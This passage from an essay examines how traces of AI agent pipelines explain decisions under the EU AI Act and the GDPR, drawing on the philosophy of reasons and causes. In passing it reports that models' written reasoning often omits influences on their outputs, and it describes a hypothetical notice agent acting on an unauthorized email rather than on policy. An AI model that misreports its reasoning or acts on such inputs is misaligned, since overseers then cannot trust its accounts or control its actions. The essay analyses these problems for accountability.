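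The guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The consultation on them ran until July 23, 2026. The European Commission plans separate guidance on the requirements and on how responsibilities divide between companies. Its guidance on monitoring after release, one of the purposes of the logs, is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin.

Technical standards are also late. The Omnibus gives their delay as a reason for the postponement, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the delay became central to the negotiations. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonized standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. An international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. The retailer can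 use OpenTelemetry's conventions in the meantime, but following them does not give it that presumption.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on explanations under the GDPR began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post about the case, her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her.

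Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not provide the information. The decision was final, but the claimant, CK, still had to enforce it. According to Inventa, an intellectual property firm, the company gave only limited explanations and invoked trade secrets. The court handling enforcement then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do.

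*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes the Court's ruling of February 27, 2025. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let the person challenge the decision.

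Handing over an algorithm does not achieve this, because most people could not work out from it what had happened to their data. Thomas Helbing, who summarizes data protection cases, notes that the Court rejected a full description of every step for the same reason. A company therefore can't meet the duty by sending the applicant a complete trace.

The Court held that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, discussed in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. The retailer could therefore ask to withhold its prompts from the applicant, but it would have to give them to the authority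 or court.

An earlier judgment shows why Dun & Bradstreet owed an explanation even though the phone operator had made the refusal. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores but left the decision to its customers. In 2023, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the customer relies heavily on it. If an outside company ran the retailer's scoring agent and the agent's score largely determined the refusal, that company could also owe the applicant an explanation.

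### The additional right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

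The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that Article 86 still applies when a person takes part in the decision. If an employee of the retailer genuinely reviewed each refusal, the applicant might lose her claim under Article 15(1)(h) but keep the one under Article 86.

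It is unclear whether she could use Article 86 today. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply to Annex III until December 2027.

### What a complete trace would satisfy

Suppose the retailer kept every agent's context, output, tool calls and model version for the loan decision, and that all the rules applied:

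| Provision | What the trace contributes | What the retailer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Automatic records of inputs, outputs and versions | Make sure that people can use them to spot risks and modifications |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | The logs to keep | Store them for at least six months |
| Article 86 | Each agent's part in the decision | Identify the main elements and explain them clearly |
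| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The personal data that reached each agent | Explain how the pipeline used the data, in terms the applicant can understand |

Even a modest explanation could help the applicant. If the retailer told her that it had counted 14 late payments out of 112 against a limit of 10%, she could reply that nine of the 14 fell during the bank strike. She could find the mistake even if the retailer did not know about it. Templates like those of Huynh and colleagues could produce this kind of explanation from a provenance record.

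Explaining what would have changed the result is harder. With 11 late payments instead of 14, the applicant would have been within the policy agent's limit, but the pipeline might still have reached the same result. In the expert's replays, restoring the strike often didn't save the supplier, because the email remained. If the lending pipeline behaves similarly, the retailer would be giving the applicant a false assurance if it told her that fewer late payments would have changed the result without running its own replays.

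The retailer might also argue that it need not mention the email, which contains none of the applicant's personal data. She could answer that, under the procedure "actually applied", an email about reducing small loans could change the outcome. This question did not arise in the Dun & Bradstreet case, and the AI Act does not define a decision's "main elements".

### Too little in the log, or too much

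*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or supervision that doesn't happen in practice, and a log of model calls may not show these causes. For example, the retailer's trace would show that nobody reviewed the refusal, but not who decided that no review was needed.

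On this view, the law already requires more than most companies record. A harsher criticism is that Article 12 requires too little. It does not mention links between agents, although errors can spread from one agent to another. Nugteren notes in a policy brief that Singapore's framework for agentic AI warns of this risk. The retailer could log each agent's output in a separate system, without connecting the summary to the policy check, and claim that this was appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could disagree, but it could not cite a minimum list of what must be logged, as it can for biometric systems.

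The case against heavier logging starts with the GDPR, which requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A full trace contains a copy of the applicant's payment history for each agent that received it, and may also contain employees' emails and notes about other customers. A thief could steal any of these copies or an employee could misuse them, and most of them concern decisions that nobody will ever dispute.

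Few people would read these records either. If the retailer received 10,000 applications a month and each run produced 10,000 tokens, six months of logs would contain 600 million tokens, or about 450 million words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need around 15 years to finish them. Software can search the logs, but the investigators at OpenAI found that AI analysts made mistakes that people had to catch.

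The two sides disagree more about content than about links. Identifiers, model versions and the names of the people who approved a step take up little space and reveal little about applicants, so the retailer could record them for every decision. But these records would not show that the summary had left out the bank strike unless somebody also kept the text. The retailer could encrypt the text, store it apart from the rest of the trace and open it only when an applicant complains, which would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it.

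## Causal histories and reasons

Suppose the retailer gives the supplier's lawyer the text of every step in the run that ended the supplier's contract. The lawyer can trace the notice back to individual rows of delivery data, but may still ask why the retailer ended the contract. Philosophers would disagree about whether the lawyer already has the answer, because they disagree about what it takes to explain an action.

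### Explaining an event by its causes

David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, the events and conditions that brought it about. In his example of a car crash, the causes include an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has causes of its own, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless, and those are causes of the crash too. The history goes back so far that nobody could state all of it, so every explanation people give is partial.

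By this standard, the trace explains the notice in unusual detail. Lewis's account also makes arguments about "the" cause less contentious. If one person blames the tire and another blames the driver, both can be right about the history but differ over which part matters for their purposes, perhaps because it is easiest to fix or most blameworthy. An engineer at the retailer might name the missing port strike, while the lawyer might name the email asking for fewer suppliers.

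Information about what the causal history does not contain also counts as explanation. Lewis imagines someone who asks why a CIA man was there when a statesman dropped dead, and learns that it was a coincidence. The answer names no cause, but it rules out a plot. If an expert gave the old and new versions of the scoring model the same summary and got the same score, the retailer could similarly rule out the model update as a cause.

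Many why-questions include a contrast, even if the speaker leaves it unstated. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because a university there invited him. He also liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but he would have had that reason for visiting any of the others, so it doesn't answer the question. In the supplier's case, the choice of contrast decides whether the email belongs in the answer:

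- Why did the retailer end this supplier's contract rather than another's? The email asked for fewer suppliers in general, so it could have contributed to ending either contract. The difference lies in the delivery figures.
- Why did the retailer end the contract rather than keep it? The email may now be part of the answer, along with the figures.

The retailer could truthfully answer the question about other suppliers when the lawyer had meant the one about keeping the contract.

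Lewis lists several ways in which true information can make a poor explanation. There may be too little of it, or it may be too jumbled to absorb. The person giving it may have had no good grounds for it, or may fail to correct a mistake the listener already holds. A full trace could easily be too jumbled. The notice gives too little information, because it leaves out the strike.

Lewis holds that these faults can occur when giving information about anything complicated, including Melbourne's trams, and that explanation needs no special theory of communication. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) instead starts from communication, and observes that psychologists who study explanation have learned more from philosophers than the reverse.

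Lewis treats a person's reasons as part of the causal history of what they do. A complete history of the notice would therefore include the retailer's reason, if it had one. But causal histories also include remote causes, such as the birth of the driver's grandmother in the history of the crash. The lawyer wants to know the retailer's motivating reason, the consideration it acted on, and needs a way to distinguish it from the other causes.

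### Reasons and other causes

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a special sense, as a request for the person's reason for acting. Suppose somebody knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump. The face explains the accident, but the person had no reason for knocking the cup off.

She also compares a shopping list with a detective's record of what the shopper buys. The two might contain the same words. If butter is on the list and the shopper buys margarine, the shopper has made the mistake, but if the detective then records the margarine as "butter", the mistake is in the record.

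Like the detective's record, the retailer's trace can be accurate throughout and still not show what the retailer was trying to do. For that, the lawyer needs something like the shopping list, such as the supplier policy. The policy excuses delays caused by a port strike, so comparing it with the trace shows that the retailer made a mistake in carrying it out.

Anscombe's distinction left open how a reason is connected to the action it explains. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Donald Davidson overturned that consensus. His 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

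A primary reason, in Davidson's sense, consists of a favorable attitude toward actions of a certain kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that the action is of that kind. A cook who adds sage to a stew wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. The attitude and the belief show why the action appealed to the cook. Davidson adds that the primary reason must cause the action.

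He needs the causal condition because a person can have one reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason. In one of his examples, a man who is poisoning Charles wants to save him pain but also wants him out of the way. Only the causal connection can make one of these the reason he acted, and the man may be wrong about which it was. The retailer could be in a similar position if its managers want reliable suppliers and also want fewer of them.

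A false belief can provide a reason. Davidson describes a man who boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to go to England, but the plane is bound for London, Ontario. His false belief explains why he boarded. Similarly, the retailer's reason could be that the supplier broke the policy, even though the supplier had not. Proving the finding wrong would give the lawyer a good argument against the decision, but it would not show that the retailer acted for some other reason.

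The lawyer also can't infer the reason for a decision from its result. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to turn on a light and also alerts a prowler, though he had no reason to alert one. Similarly, ending the contract left the retailer with one fewer supplier, but this doesn't show that the retailer ended it in order to have fewer suppliers.

Davidson's view that reasons are causes became dominant, though it still has critics. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that this view has caused confusion about the role of an agent's own reasons in explaining their actions, and offers a more minimal account.

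### A cause that works in the wrong way

A consideration may favor an action and cause it without being the reason for it. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief favored letting go and caused him to let go, but he never chose to do it.

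The chain of causes can also go astray outside the person. In another case Davidson discusses, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. One could perhaps exclude this case by requiring events to follow the man's plan. For the climber, Davidson gave up hope of spelling out how a desire and a belief must cause an action for the action to be intentional. He still thought that reasons are causes, but he did not think anyone could define acting for a reason in purely causal terms.

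In software, there are many ways for an input to cause an action other than by giving a reason for it. Suppose the manager who asked for fewer suppliers had pasted an old termination notice below the request. The notice agent's model might copy the old notice because it resembled the text the model was about to write. The email would then have caused the new notice, but the consideration it contained in favor of sending one would have played no part. A very long email could also cause a notice through its length, if the software made room for it by cutting the agent's instruction to check for excuses.

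A trace would contain the whole email in both cases. A reader who saw the request for fewer suppliers followed by a notice would find it natural to connect them.

### Triggers and the arrangements behind them

A trace may correctly identify what triggered an action without showing why that trigger had that effect. Fred Dretske draws this distinction in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). When somebody moves a computer mouse, the movement is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, for example, turning off the screen.

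The supplier's review has causes of both kinds at every step:

| Result | Triggering cause | Possible structuring causes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without the strike | The collecting agent's figures arrive | An instruction to keep summaries short, and the model's training |
| Finding of a breach | The summary arrives | The limit of 10%, and a design that gives the policy agent no other delivery data |
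| Notice | The finding arrives | The notice agent's instructions, and the decision to let it write without review |

A trace mostly contains the triggering causes. If the retailer records content, the trace also includes the agents' instructions, but not who wrote them or for what purpose. A trace of a later run doesn't record the model's training, so the OpenAI agents' transcripts, for example, could not show how training had shaped their behavior.

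Suppose that managers had met in the spring and lowered the limit from 15% to 10% because they wanted fewer suppliers. Under the old limit, the policy agent would have found no breach, since 12.5% of the supplier's deliveries were late. The wish for fewer suppliers would then be a cause of every notice that depended on the lower limit, even if no agent had ever read the email. The lawyer would be right to suspect that the retailer wanted fewer suppliers, but the evidence would be in the minutes of the spring meeting.

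Dretske used the distinction to defend a causal role for the mind. He argued that biological events trigger a person's behavior, but that facts about what the person's internal states represent can be structuring causes of it. Other philosophers dispute that meaning can be a cause in this way. The retailer's case is easier in this respect, because people chose the limit and connected the agents, and may have written down why.

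### When a reason belongs to the company

The manager who wrote the email had a reason for wanting fewer suppliers, but that reason isn't automatically the retailer's. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company can act for its own reasons because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of teaching slides on his work, describes two components of this structure. One is a chart of who holds which position and responsibility, and the other is a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's, based on how people made it and the policy behind it. The same event can then be both an executive signing a letter and a company ending a contract.

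In French's account, a company acts for corporate reasons when its act is consistent with carrying out an established policy. The supplier's notice was inconsistent with the policy's exception for strikes, so on a strict reading the retailer had no corporate reason for sending it. But this would mean that a company never acts for a reason when it applies a policy by mistake, whereas Davidson's traveler clearly had a reason for boarding the wrong plane. A better test is whether the act fitted the policy given what the company had officially found. The retailer had found that the supplier was over the limit, so by this test it had a corporate reason for sending the notice.

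Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), give another argument for separating a group's reasons from those of its members. Suppose that three managers decide whether to end a contract, and the policy requires this if the supplier is over the limit and has no excuse:

| | Over the limit? | No excuse? | End the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
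| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The managers keep the supplier if they vote on the outcome, but end the contract if they vote on the two conditions and apply the policy to the results. The company's reason for ending it would be that the supplier was over the limit and had no excuse, although only one of the three managers believed both. Nobody could discover that reason just by polling the managers, because they would also need to know which procedure the company had adopted.

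It follows that a consideration counts as the company's reason only if it entered the decision through a procedure that the company had authorized. Together with Davidson's conditions and the problem of the climber, this gives four tests:

| Test | The finding of a breach | The email |
|---|---|---|
| Did it favor ending the contract, by the company's own aims? | Yes, under the policy | Only if the company had adopted the aim of having fewer suppliers |
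| Did it enter through an authorized procedure? | Yes, since the policy agent's job was to supply it | Probably not, since it came from a shared store of notes |
| Did it help cause the notice? | Probably, according to the replays | Probably, according to the replays |
| Did it do so because of what it said? | Probably | Unknown |

The email may therefore have been a cause of the notice without being the retailer's reason. But this distinction could make it too easy for the retailer to avoid responsibility. Managers who know that the notice agent reads their emails and acts on them can let it continue, then disown the result on the grounds that no policy mentions fewer suppliers. Critics of French similarly argue that real decisions often don't follow a company's official structure. The test is fairer if it counts a practice as authorized when the people in charge know about it and let it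 continue.

Even if the email was nobody's official reason, the retailer has to answer for the notice. French distinguishes finding out who did something from holding somebody accountable, which depends on an existing relationship such as a contract or a promise. The retailer had a contract with the supplier. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, go further and base a company's moral agency on relationships and communication, whereas much earlier work focused on whether a company can identify moral reasons for itself. Following their approach, the lawyer could focus less on what happened inside the pipeline than on whether the retailer can give the supplier a justification and stand by it.

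### Four routes from the trace to a reason

The lawyer could look for the retailer's reason in what the agents wrote, in replays, in records of who authorized what, or in the pattern across many decisions, but none of these covers all four tests.

The agents' recorded reasoning bears most directly on what counted in favor of the notice. If the notice agent wrote that it was acting on the finding of a breach, the lawyer learns what reason the agent gave for acting. The delivery rows can't show this, because the same 14 late deliveries could be grounds for ending a contract, renegotiating it or offering help.

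People usually know their own reasons without looking for evidence, as Davidson points out, although they are sometimes wrong. Nobody has shown that a model's written reasoning deserves similar trust, and the experiments with planted hints show that it often omits an influence. Even an accurate account would give only the notice agent's reason. If a new employee ended a contract to impress a supervisor, we would not conclude that the company had ended it for that purpose.

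Replays address the causal test. They can show that a consideration made a difference when no agent mentioned it, as they did with the email. By themselves, they do not separate a reason from an accident like the climber's, because removing the email also removes the old notice pasted below it. An expert could deal with this particular problem by adding the strike back to the summary and testing two altered emails:

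1. One keeps the request for fewer suppliers and leaves out the old notice.
2. The other keeps the old notice but asks for more suppliers.

If the agent ends the contract mostly when the email asks for fewer suppliers, the request is causing the decision. If it does so mostly when the old notice is present, the model is probably copying the notice. Rewording the request would also help check this, since a consideration should have much the same effect in different words. But the expert can test only for accidental influences that somebody has thought of, and replays can't show whether the retailer had ever adopted the aim of having fewer suppliers.

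Records of authorization can help with that. They include the policy and its earlier versions, the minutes of the meeting that approved notices without review, and any delegation from a manager to the pipeline. The lawyer could learn from these records whether the email's author had the authority to set purchasing goals. They are also the most likely place to find the structuring causes of the notice.

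Such records can mislead because an authorized reason may have had no effect on the decision. A company that wants to drop a supplier can look for a rule the supplier has broken and cite that instead of its real reason. The paperwork would be in order, just as the poisoner could truthfully say that he wanted to spare Charles pain. The scope of a permission may also be unclear. A developer gave the notice agent a tool for reading notes, perhaps to look up addresses. That doesn't mean the retailer approved every opinion somebody might leave in the notes as a reason to end contracts.

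Patterns across many decisions can expose an aim that nobody wrote down. Suppose the retailer's summaries put 150 suppliers within the limit in the month before the email arrived, and another 150 in the month after it:

| | Suppliers within the limit | Notices sent to them |
|---|---|---|
| Month before the email | 150 | 3 |
| Month after the email | 150 | 24 |

The late-delivery rule can't explain these notices. The rate rose from 2% to 16%, and the lawyer could reasonably suspect that the pipeline had begun to act on the request for fewer suppliers. But the retailer updated its scoring model two days after the email arrived, so nearly all the later reviews also used the new model, and the table can't show whether the email or the new model caused the increase.

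It could not settle any single case either. If the old rate had continued, about three of the 24 suppliers would have received a notice anyway, and the figures don't show which three. A reason can also leave no pattern. Gilbert Ryle analyzed boasting from vanity in terms of how a person generally behaves, and Davidson mentions the common objection that a man may boast from vanity just once.

### When a company follows a rule

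One could reply that this search is unnecessary in a pipeline governed by rules. If the policy is to end a contract when more than 10% of deliveries are late, and 12.5% were late, then the rule and the figures are the whole reason for ending it.

This reply works well for ordinary software. Suppose that a short program had made the decision:

```python
if late / total > 0.10:
    end_contract(supplier)
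```

Given the inputs 14 and 112, this program ends the contract. An email in a store of notes has no effect on the result, because the program never reads the store. The code and a trace of the inputs would completely explain how the program reached its result.

It would be odd, though, to add that the program wanted reliable suppliers. Jonathan Bennett makes a similar point in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* about describing a thermostat as if it had beliefs and goals. He thinks we can learn something from such a description, but that it is also partly wrong, because a single mechanism explains all the behavior in question. If the program's rule serves a purpose, the purpose belongs to the people who adopted it. Anyone who asks why they chose 10% needs to know about the spring meeting.

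The reply is also weaker for the retailer's pipeline than for this program, because the pipeline's agents receive the policy as text, along with other text, and nothing guarantees that they apply only the policy. A reader who assumed the rule was the reason would have missed the effect of the email.

The retailer could also give either of two rules as its reason for the notice. The written policy excuses strikes, but the policy agent only compared 12.5% with 10%. If the retailer says it acted on the written policy, the notice was a mistake. If it says it acted on the simpler rule its pipeline applied, the notice was correct under that rule, but the retailer has to explain why it replaced its policy with a harsher one. It can't claim the written policy's authority for a result that only the simpler rule supports.

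### Reasons as patterns

Interpretivists reply differently. They hold that having certain beliefs and aims consists in behaving in a way that those beliefs and aims make sense of. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). On this view, the retailer's reason is whatever best fits its conduct as a whole, and it would be a mistake to look for a further fact hidden in the model's calculations or in a manager's head.

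The view suits companies, which have no single mind to examine. It also explains why the lawyer would learn more from the pattern of notices than from a sentence in the notice agent's reasoning. Davidson himself agreed that giving a reason redescribes an action and places it in a familiar pattern.

He denied that this was enough. In an example he takes from A. I. Melden, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows how to do it by raising his arm, and raises his arm. This fits the pattern of signaling, but the driver may have raised his arm for another reason. An interpretivist can answer that a richer pattern would distinguish the two reasons, for instance if the driver also raises his arm on straight roads whenever he sees a friend.

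That richer pattern is often unavailable for people, because nobody can return the driver to the same moment and remove the turn. An expert with the original models can do something close to this with an AI agent. An interpretivist could count the replays as part of the agent's behavior, and would then have much of the evidence that Davidson's causal condition requires. The two sides would still disagree when two reasons predict the same decision in every replay. The interpretivist would conclude that there is no fact about which reason the agent acted on, while Davidson would say that one of them may have caused the action even if nobody can tell which.

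The interpretivist also has to decide whether to interpret the notice agent's behavior or the retailer's. The replays suggest that the agent was more likely to end contracts when somebody had asked for fewer suppliers. The retailer's behavior also includes the policy its managers approved, the exceptions they have granted, and what they do when they learn about the strike. If they then let the notice stand, it becomes more plausible to interpret it as the retailer's attempt to reduce its suppliers, although the trace hasn't changed. That interpretation becomes less plausible if they restore the contract and stop the agent from reading the notes.
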